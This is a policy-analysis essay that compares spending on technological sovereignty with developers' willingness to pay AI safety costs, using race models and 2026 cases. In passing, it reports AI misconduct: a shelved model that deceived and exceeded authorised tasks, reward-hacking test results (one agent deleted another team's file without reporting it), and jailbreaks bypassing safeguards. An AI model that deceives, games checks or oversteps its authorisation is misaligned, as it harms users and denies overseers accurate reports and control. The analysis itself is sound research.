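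None of the seven conditions explains why Munich reversed its decision, since its scores are the same in 2003 and 2017. By 2017 the city had a new mayor, there had been years of complaints, and the council's priorities had changed. Munich is also one of the few cases where the same body made the decision and paid for it, so the reversal suggests that even a voluntary purchase may not reflect a permanent preference.

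### How much twelve rows can show

Of the conditions that might lead states and firms to pay, the evidence best supports a rule that also binds competitors, provided that an affordable substitute exists. Compensation seems to matter when those who must comply cannot afford to, but Britain managed without it by giving large operators more time. Exemptions help governments keep the cheaper part of a policy when they cannot defend all of it. A named adversary may be needed to start a costly policy, but it clearly does not guarantee that anyone will keep paying.

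The comparison cannot separate the effects of conditions that occur together. Rules that bind rivals come from governments, which usually make firms pay and then need some way to check compliance. If such rules succeed, any of these features could be the reason. Separating them would require unusual cases, such as an industry that bound all its own members and paid the cost itself.

The link between the rivals condition and payment could also be due to chance. Among the six cases where competitors matter and the cost was clearly paid or refused, the condition held fully in three, the same three where someone paid. Three cases picked at random would match those three one time in 20. But we looked at seven conditions, so the chance that at least one would separate the paid cases from the refused ones this well could be as high as 35%.

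Even that calculation wrongly assumes that the cases are independent. Britain banned Huawei partly because of American sanctions, and China's limits on Nvidia chips respond to American export policy. The twelve rows cover about six separate episodes: telecom equipment, chips, clouds, data storage, Chinese models and Munich. If the rivalry between the United States and China counts as one episode, there are only four.

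The House chairs' proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, would be close to a fair test. Contractors would face the same adversary, substitutes and prices as other American companies, but their competitors for federal work would have to follow the same rule. If contractors gave up Chinese models and still won contracts at higher prices, while similar companies without government customers kept using the models, the case for binding rivals equally would be much stronger. Checking compliance would be harder than with Huawei's equipment, because a company can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product, as Cursor did until an outside developer identified it.

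## Deciding whether the result carries over to AI alignment

States and firms paid for control most readily when a rule also bound their competitors. Whether they would pay for safe AI under the same conditions depends on what they thought they were buying. A government that paid for protection from one danger might pay for protection from another. If a government mainly wanted factories or a lead over a rival, we can infer little from its spending about how it would treat a dangerous AI system.

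### What the payments bought

One way to tell whether a government was paying for security or for industrial policy is to ask whether it would have accepted an equally good product from a foreign supplier it trusted. Such a supplier would remove the danger without helping domestic industry, so a government that would have accepted the product was paying for security. This test doesn't detect a third motive, gaining an advantage over a rival. For that, we can ask whether the government would still have paid if its rival had gained the same protection.

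The American and British removals of Huawei equipment pass this test most clearly, because neither country had a large maker of mobile network equipment to favour and both let operators buy from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland.

China's limits on Nvidia chips are harder to judge, because every foreign supplier of comparable chips was subject to American export controls. Chinese officials worried that H200s would hold back domestic chipmakers, so they might have restricted even a supplier they trusted, though perhaps less severely.

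Sovereign clouds give a mixed result. France's ownership rule excludes both Japanese and American companies. For AI models, however, the EU has asked for a foreign supplier it can rely on. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, visited Washington to join an American-led supply-chain alliance, and that his first request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. He did not get it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, also focuses on guaranteed access to foreign systems, but because a successful European project would be extremely expensive, so Europe might well fail the test if building at home were cheap.

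The test for data localization is whether storage in a trusted country would have satisfied the government. Denmark accepted such storage as long as its authorities could still obtain the records. India's central bank did not accept it for payment data, but it also didn't require Indian ownership of the servers. It seems to have wanted power over the payment companies more than business for Indian ones. *Digital disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) describes a wider movement of this kind, in which governments assert sovereignty to limit the power that technology companies gain from running infrastructure.

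The US restriction on chip exports is the clearest example of spending to gain an advantage over a rival, since it would lose its purpose if China had equally good chips. Some writers also see sovereignty as a way to gain an advantage. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that nations with more control over their AI will hold a strategic advantage over those with less. Spending to get ahead of rivals is poor evidence of what a country would spend on AI safety, because preventing an AI disaster would protect its rivals too.

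### Protectionism or security

Critics of sovereignty policies think that security is often a pretext for protectionism. IMD, a Swiss business school, says digital sovereignty is more often a political slogan than a measurable objective. It would define the term as the freedom to choose among varied suppliers and switch between them cheaply, with regulators judging each supplier's risk on evidence instead of nationality. If the critics are right, a ban on a whole country's companies mainly protects domestic ones, and the extra cost that customers pay is a subsidy to those companies. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, has dismissed Europe's ambitions as backward and counterproductive, according to Reiners. His government has a commercial interest in this argument because it wants its allies to buy American technology.

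The best-known argument for the security reading is Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized interdependence* (2019). They argue that economic networks tend to concentrate power in a few hubs, contrary to the view that globalisation has spread it among many centres. A state that controls a hub can gather information from the network or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"), provided it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. They examined the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which differ in these respects, and found what they expected in both cases.

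This directly answers IMD. If a foreign government can order a supplier to spy on its customers or cut them off, the supplier's nationality is evidence of risk, however well the company has behaved.

Europeans saw an example on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the government ended the order on 30 June.

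Reiners considers European fears of a "kill switch" overblown, arguing that the American government was reacting hastily to a reported way around Fable's safeguards and has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies. This is a plausible account of its intentions. It is less reassuring to a hospital or ministry that relies on the model, because such institutions would lose access whatever the reason for the order.

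Security and industrial motives can drive the same policy. Encompass' *Can digital sovereignty and European competitiveness be aligned* describes leaders who fear being cut off from American services and need European technology champions to replace them. The timing suggests that security mattered more, though. European governments have wanted such champions for decades, but Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, attribute the recent acceleration to the Trump administration's hostility towards the EU in 2025. Security probably started most of these policies, and industrial interests then shaped their terms. The removal of Huawei equipment is the best guide to what governments pay for security alone. For chips and clouds, we should subtract the part of the spending that served industrial policy, but nobody knows how large it is.

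### A model of when a developer pays

Even a payment made purely for security may not carry over, because the benefits of safety go to different people. Suppose Alder could spend c on a measure that removes a chance p of its AI model causing a disaster. The disaster would cost every developer L, as customers lost trust and governments imposed emergency rules, and it would cost Alder a further M in lawsuits and lost reputation. If Alder's rivals do not take the same measure, Alder also suffers a competitive loss d. It pays alone when

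p(L + M) > c + d.

Let p be 1%, L $1,000 million, M $200 million, c $5 million and d $10 million. The benefit to Alder is 1% of $1,200 million, or $12 million. The cost is $15 million, so Alder refuses. If a rule binds its rivals, d falls to zero and the cost falls to $5 million, so Alder pays, even though its opinion of the danger has not changed.

Other changes can also alter the decision.

| Situation | Benefit ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Does Alder pay? |
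|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals free to skip the measure | 12 | 15 | No |
| A rule binds rivals | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| Rivals free, but a liability law raises M to $600 million | 16 | 15 | Yes |
| Rivals free, but the government refunds $4 million | 12 | 11 | Yes |
| A rule binds rivals, but Alder thinks p is 0.4% | 4.8 | 5 | No |
| A rule binds rivals, but the measure costs $20 million | 12 | 20 | No |

The last two rows show the limits of binding rivals. A developer that doubts the danger or faces a high enough safety tax will still refuse if it can.

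Alder might still want a law that forced it to pay the $20 million. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 1% chance of causing the disaster, so the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 4.9%. A law that removed the danger from all five would be worth roughly $51 million to Alder (4.9% of $1,000 million plus 1% of $200 million). Alder would gain from the law but would gain more by breaking it while the others obeyed, so somebody has to enforce it.

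Alder's formula also leaves out losses to everyone outside the industry. If a disaster would cost the public $100 billion, removing a 1% chance of it is worth $1 billion to them. A government that counts those losses should want far more safety than developers would choose, even under a common rule.

Sovereignty is different because most of its benefit goes to the buyer. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a foreign government cuts off Alder's cloud, which would cost Alder $300 million. Moving to the domestic cloud is then worth $15 million a year, more than the $10 million premium. Its rivals' choices do not weaken this protection. If they stay with the foreign cloud and lose access, Alder may even gain their customers. But a developer that makes its own model safe remains exposed to disasters that its rivals cause.

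Telecom networks fall between these two cases. A rural carrier that removes Huawei equipment protects the people who call its customers, and may also protect a nearby military base. Much of the benefit therefore goes to others, which is one reason governments had to order the work. But nearly all the beneficiaries lived in the country that gave the order, so one government could weigh nearly all the benefit against the cost. With AI, much of the benefit would go to people abroad, and foreign developers may remain free to skip the safety measure. The telecom case is therefore a better guide to safety rules within a country than to agreements between countries.

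### What published race models add

Alder can only pay or refuse, and its rivals do not react. Economists and AI researchers have built models in which developers choose how much safety to give up and respond to one another.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

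If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when every team's safety level is s = μ/(en), and no team can then do better by changing its own level alone. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

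With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages depend on invented units, so only the direction of the effects matters. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

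A government that fears a rival's success will pay more for sovereignty, but in this model the same fear makes it accept more risk of disaster. The fear that drove spending on chips and telecom equipment could therefore reduce spending on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.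 In a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm outside the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win.

Acting alone looks more promising in their model than in Alder's example. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less reason to hurry. In Alder's case, this response would reduce d, and once d fell below $7 million, Alder would pay without any rule. But it would be hard to make the commitment believable, since Alder could secretly speed up again.

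The full version of the safety-tax model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes the price of computing, which makes a sovereignty cost easier to interpret. Safety grows with the computing used for it at a rate α, and performance at a rate β, while θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, more expensive computing reduces the chance of disaster only if θ is greater than α/β. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing, θ has to exceed 1. A cost ratio k of 1.2 for every developer could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

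Each of these models makes an assumption about who suffers from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster but bear the whole risk themselves. Alder's L would then be zero and its M large, which makes safety much more like sovereignty. That assumption may fit a faulty product that ruins its maker, but it does not fit a catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race of this kind. They tended to match their rival's previous choice. They chose the unsafe option less often when the private risk was highest, but the estimates of that effect are too imprecise to rely on. The matching is consistent with the importance of rivals in the sovereignty cases, though the players had much less at stake than companies do.

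### Arguments for and against transfer

The best reason to expect states to pay for AI alignment as they have paid for technological sovereignty is that both kinds of spending respond to a loss of control. A state that fears a foreign supplier could switch off its essential systems is worried that someone else will decide what those systems do. An AI that does not reliably follow its operators' intentions creates the same problem even when no foreigner is involved, and a state may find it harder to switch off that AI than to replace a foreign cloud service.

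Paying for control over technology and paying for AI safety are also both forms of insurance. Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline*, argues that dependence on foreign technology is cheap and harmless most of the time but catastrophic in a bad year, so its average cost is a poor guide to what protection is worth. Governments acted on this reasoning when they removed Huawei equipment without first proving that the company had used it to spy. A government that demanded proof of an AI disaster before paying for safety would apply a stricter standard than it applied to telecom equipment.

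The June order against Anthropic is some evidence that officials can apply that reasoning to AI, since they stopped two commercial products over a suspected weakness in a safeguard. But the order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost, so it doesn't show that the government would accept a large or permanent cost itself.

On the other hand, safety policy has no adversary to name, since the dangerous system may come from a company that its own government regards as a national asset. This difference matters less than it seems to, because a named adversary was about as common among the costs that states and firms refused as among those they paid. The lack of an adversary probably makes a safety policy harder to start, but there is less reason to think it makes one harder to continue.

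Checking that an AI system is safe is also much harder than checking that a Huawei radio has been removed. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the company, government bodies and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no jailbreak (a way of bypassing safeguards) that worked very broadly. The US government still judged a narrower jailbreak serious enough to stop the model, while Anthropic thought it trivial. Alignment is probably harder to check than safeguards against misuse, since a system might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. A government could therefore pay for alignment work for years without knowing whether the work had succeeded.

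Finally, no large domestic industry profits from safety. Ericsson and Nokia gained from the Huawei bans, and Huawei gained from China's limits on Nvidia, so some companies had a reason to defend each policy. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax code to create a similar interest in safety. They say AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the laboratories keep the rewards while society bears the most serious risks. They argue that ordinary regulation is largely unavailable in the United States because people see it as holding back only American firms. A tax credit for safety research would avoid that objection. In Alder's case, a credit of just over $3 million would be enough. Taxpayers would then pay part of the safety tax, as they did for rural carriers.

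Lack of verification is the most serious of these objections, because a government cannot easily enforce a rule or justify compensation if nobody can tell whether the money made AI safer. The lack of a domestic interest is less serious, since governments can create one with money and have sometimes acted at great cost without one.

The conditions under which states and firms paid therefore carry over better than the amounts they paid. China's k of 1.2 to 1.5 for inference is not an estimate of the safety tax it would accept. We should expect developers acting alone to pay small safety taxes, or larger ones that mainly protect their own business. We should expect them to pay more under an enforced rule that also binds their rivals, especially where inspectors can check the work. Agreements between hostile states will probably be hardest, because each fears the other's success and neither can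 easily inspect the other's laboratories.

### Whether sovereignty adds competitors

Efforts to gain sovereignty could also worsen this forecast by creating more developers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ and e both at 1 and nobody knowing any team's capability, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while adding a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%. A serious new competitor could therefore raise the risk considerably if few exist already.

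Most states will not join the race to build better AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes that sovereign AI is only partly feasible for all but a handful of countries. It recommends negotiated guarantees of access, local control of inference, open-weight models as a backup, and regional cooperation. A country that runs someone else's model on its own servers protects itself from some losses of access without joining the race.

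Europe could be an exception. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by AI experts published the day before the order against Anthropic, urges Europe to invest heavily in computing and join the frontier race. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, replies that Europe should concentrate on adopting useful models well, because it needs them more than the most powerful ones. A state that took Caudron's advice could still spend a lot on sovereignty, but it would put less pressure on frontier developers to cut corners on safety.

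According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, subsidizing a developer that has fallen behind usually brings it into closer competition with the leaders, which is bad for safety. But Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy can improve safety when θ is low, because a wide gap would otherwise push the weaker developer to take more risks. Their model has a fixed number of players, so it applies better to subsidizing an existing developer than to creating a new one.

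A cautious sovereign project could even help, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can encourage private rivals to slow down. A government that builds its own AI because it fears falling behind is unlikely to run such a project, though it might if foreign suppliers had already guaranteed it access to their models. The United States gave Europe another reason to race when it refused the guarantee that Viola requested. The June order did the same, even though its stated purpose was security. A state that restricts a dangerous model may therefore need to reassure its allies about access, or the restriction could reduce safety by creating more competitors.

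### Market access and superficial compliance

A government without a frontier developer of its own can still make foreign developers pay by setting conditions for selling in its market, as India's central bank did with Mastercard. A safety condition would bind every company that sells there, so it would reduce the competitive loss, d. If 40% of Alder's $10 million loss would occur in that market, the rule lowers d to $6 million. Alder's total cost then falls to $11 million, below its benefit of $12 million, so Alder adopts the measure everywhere.

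This works best when the measure is part of the model itself. If Alder can add a filter for one country and remove it elsewhere, it will probably give different customers different protection, as Apple did with encryption in China. Market access also gives a government little influence over systems that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory. Other states can retaliate, too. Burwell and Propp warn that further conflict over European technology rules could endanger a transatlantic trading relationship worth $1.5 trillion.

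The threat of losing a market deters developers from cutting corners on safety only if they are likely enough to be caught. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers reject an unsafe developer's products if they discover its carelessness. Suppose cutting corners makes one developer, Alder, 1.5 times as fast as its only rival, which is careful. Alder would then take 60% of a $100 million market if it weren't caught. If it were careful too, it would take half the market and pay $5 million for safety, leaving $45 million. Cutting corners is less profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is above 25%.

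Openness about safety work would raise that chance, but it may also reveal how capable each developer is. Armstrong and colleagues found that developers knowing one another's capabilities makes a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* found that it can also make a race safer, because developers compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability.

Superficial compliance lowers the chance that a developer is caught cutting corners. If that chance were 30% without a safety certificate, Alder could expect $42 million from cutting corners and $45 million from being careful, so it would be careful. Suppose the government then introduces a certificate that a developer can get for $1 million by preparing for the test without making its model any safer. If customers and journalists trust the certificate and stop looking, the chance of discovery might fall to 15%, and Alder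 could expect $50 million from cutting corners. A certificate that is easy to obtain can therefore be worse for safety than no certificate. When a cloud provider satisfies a sovereignty rule without giving real control, the harm falls mainly on its own customers, but a falsely certified AI system could endanger people who never used it.

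## Testing the prediction on AI safety costs already faced

The sovereignty cases suggest that AI developers acting alone will pay small safety taxes, or larger ones that mainly protect their own business, and will pay more once an enforced rule also binds their rivals. Developers have faced enough safety costs for a first test. Most of those costs have been small, so they are weaker evidence about the large taxes that matter most.

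### What safety measures cost to run

Crude safety training can make a model much worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on s1.1-32B, an open-weight model that reasons step by step. The model initially complied with about 60% of the harmful requests in the test. Training it on examples of immediate refusal reduced this to less than 1%, but also lowered its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science by 31 percentage points. Training it on examples of reasoning about a request before answering lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still complied with about 31% of harmful requests.

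Better examples can reduce the loss. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Safety scores rose by an average of 40%, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. The two papers can't be compared precisely because their models and tests differ, but the method clearly matters a great deal. Leike thought a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market. By that standard, a developer could accept the loss from the method in *STAR-1* but not the loss from the immediate refusals.

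Misuse filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, so they require extra computing every time someone uses the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which filters reduced the success rate of attempts to bypass its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased computing at inference by 23.7%, a k of about 1.24. A year later, Anthropic described a design in which a simple check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. This design increased computing by about 1% and wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests, down from 0.38%.

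Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the American safety bills of the time would account for about 1% of developers' costs. The next round might require outside audits and chips that report their location, which Alexander guesses would add "maybe another 1%". At fivefold annual growth in computing, each 1% is equivalent to a delay of just over two days.

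| Measure | Model and test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on immediate refusals | s1.1-32B, mathematics and science | 31 points of accuracy |
| Training on reasoned answers | s1.1-32B, same tests | 7 points of accuracy |
| Training on 1,000 chosen examples | DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, five reasoning tasks | 1.1% of performance |
| Misuse filters, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computing at inference | 23.7% |
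| Misuse filters, 2026 | Claude, computing at inference | About 1% |
| American safety bills | Alexander's estimate, no test | About 1%, perhaps 2% later |

Commenters on Alexander's post thought the last estimate far too low. One argued that verifying chips' locations would mean re-engineering how companies sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that safety campaigners often ask for a limit on the computing used in a training run, which restricts a developer more as its stock of chips grows. If a rule froze training runs at their current size for a year in which they would otherwise have grown fivefold, by the end of that year a developer could use only a fifth of the computing it would have chosen for a run. Alexander's estimate is plausible for paperwork and testing, but it does not cover rules that slow development directly.

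Running costs also don't include the time needed to develop a safety measure. Anthropic's filters had become cheap to run by early 2026, but later that year the company paused general releases of new frontier models because the filters weren't good enough for more capable systems. The delay probably cost the company much more than running the filters.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the security start-up Gray Swan, dates the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. Customers therefore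 waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved model, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. At fivefold annual growth, that delay is equivalent to a k of 1.08 to 1.23.

This range is an upper bound, because OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same date anyway. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The decision fits the prediction that developers will pay to protect their own business, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would pay to prevent harm to others.

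Anthropic's costs are better documented. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also accepted "costly delays" to releases and limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

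Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment, security and related projects, after dozens moved earlier (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Even at $2 million a year each, 100 employees would cost $200 million, about 0.5% of what Anthropic spends annually on computing and infrastructure at its recent rate. The progress they would have made on new models is probably worth more than their pay.

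### Six weeks or two days

The delay formula lets us compare the postponed training run with the price of sovereignty. Six weeks is 0.115 of a year, and at fivefold growth

k = 5^0.115 ≈ 1.20.

The low and high estimates of growth give 1.17 and 1.23. By this measure, Anthropic accepted about the same penalty as a Chinese firm that used Huawei's 910C chips instead of H200s.

The effect on dangerous capabilities may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Two to three days of growth corresponds to a k of about 1.01, close to Alexander's estimate for the safety bills.

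The results differ partly because the formula assumes the whole company makes no progress for six weeks, when only one large training run is delayed. Researchers are still running smaller experiments, and the January run can use whatever they learn. The results also differ because the formula estimates how far a developer falls behind in computing, while the forecasters estimated when AI will become dangerous, which depends on years of research and many training runs.

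Willingness to pay should be measured by what Anthropic expects to lose. Amodei says the continuing research will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If it made up for half, the remaining three weeks would correspond to a k of 1.10. The true k is probably between 1.01 and 1.20, and it will rise if Anthropic extends the delay, as Amodei says it may. The benefit of the delay could also be worth more than two or three days, because the company is using the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment.

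Investors did not seem to think the package very costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters). But the rise is weak evidence about the delay alone, because the same essay proposed new laws that investors might expect to help Anthropic. The company could also afford to wait, having completed the largest initial public offering on record less than two weeks earlier, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

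Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it does not. Anthropic's postponed run counts against the strictest reading of the prediction, that no developer will slow down while its rivals are free to continue. Amodei says no particular incident forced the delay. But the cost was modest, and some of the extra security protects the company's own property.

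### Fourteen days alone, sixty or more together

Amodei's essay contains a better test, because it gives two lengths for the same kind of wait. Anthropic will wait 14 days voluntarily, but Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the period. The legal wait is about four to six times as long. The company, the technology and the date are the same in both cases, and the main difference is whether rivals must wait too.

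This fits the sovereignty cases, where payment was most closely linked to a rule that bound competitors. But the 60 to 90 days are only a proposal, while the 14 days are a commitment Anthropic can keep now. People usually say they would pay more than they actually pay, and Amodei might object to the details of an actual bill. Anthropic also calls the 14-day wait an experiment, so it may lengthen the wait without a law.

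In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also say that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They gave up little by signing, but they know how their companies make decisions.

Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that the most dangerous stage of development will take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.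 Their estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't independently confirm that group's results.

If the previous model is nearly as useful for research, the developer loses little by waiting two weeks to use the new one. We would expect a company that cares about safety but fears falling behind to choose a voluntary measure that barely slows development.

### Why low cheating rates need not be costly

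Developers' models differ greatly in how often they cheat, which might suggest that some companies accept a large safety tax and others refuse it. Gray Swan's tracker tests for reward hacking, in which an AI agent meets the measure of success without properly doing the task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each version runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

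Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
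| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that recently accepted delays, made the seven models that cheated least. The tracker measures only how models behave, so it doesn't show whether the companies spent or gave up anything to achieve this.

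Reducing cheating may even make money. A customer who asks an agent to fix a program wants it to work, so an agent that tampers with the test instead is a worse product. Customers preferred early chatbots after alignment training, and the alignment tax could be negative here too. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least and is also among the most capable models on the market, so OpenAI evidently didn't have to accept a weak model to reduce cheating.

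The differences between Google's models are also larger than most of the differences between companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in nearly eight times as many runs as Gemini 4 Neon. Google made both, so its general willingness to pay for safety cannot explain the gap, but the models' size, age or training might.

The results still matter for safety. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on ordinary tasks is a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. InternetUA also cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But to measure the tax, a developer would have to train two models, identical except for the measures against cheating, and publish the cost and performance of both.

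### What governments have imposed and what they have proposed

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating frontier developers. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models there to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' sales), or €15 million if that is more. A rich company might accept such a fine to avoid a long delay, but the Commission can also order a model off the market.

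New EU liability rules will apply from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). People harmed by a defective product, including software, will not have to prove that the maker was careless. This increases the loss a developer can expect from an unsafe model. But the rules don't tell developers to slow down, so they don't test whether the EU would impose a large safety tax. The EU also has few frontier developers, so most of the cost falls on foreign companies.

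The US government has relied mainly on promises from AI companies. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Deadlines in January cover standards for controlling AI systems and reviews by company boards. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the accord is not binding. A company that missed a deadline would therefore mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the administration.

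Members of Congress have proposed much more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Power to limit the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None specified |
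| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None specified |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for what models do to third parties | Limits on growth in capability or on the resources used |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to imposing a large safety tax, because its regulator could limit how quickly a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI research. It has one Republican backer, while the other two have none. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately after the act became law.

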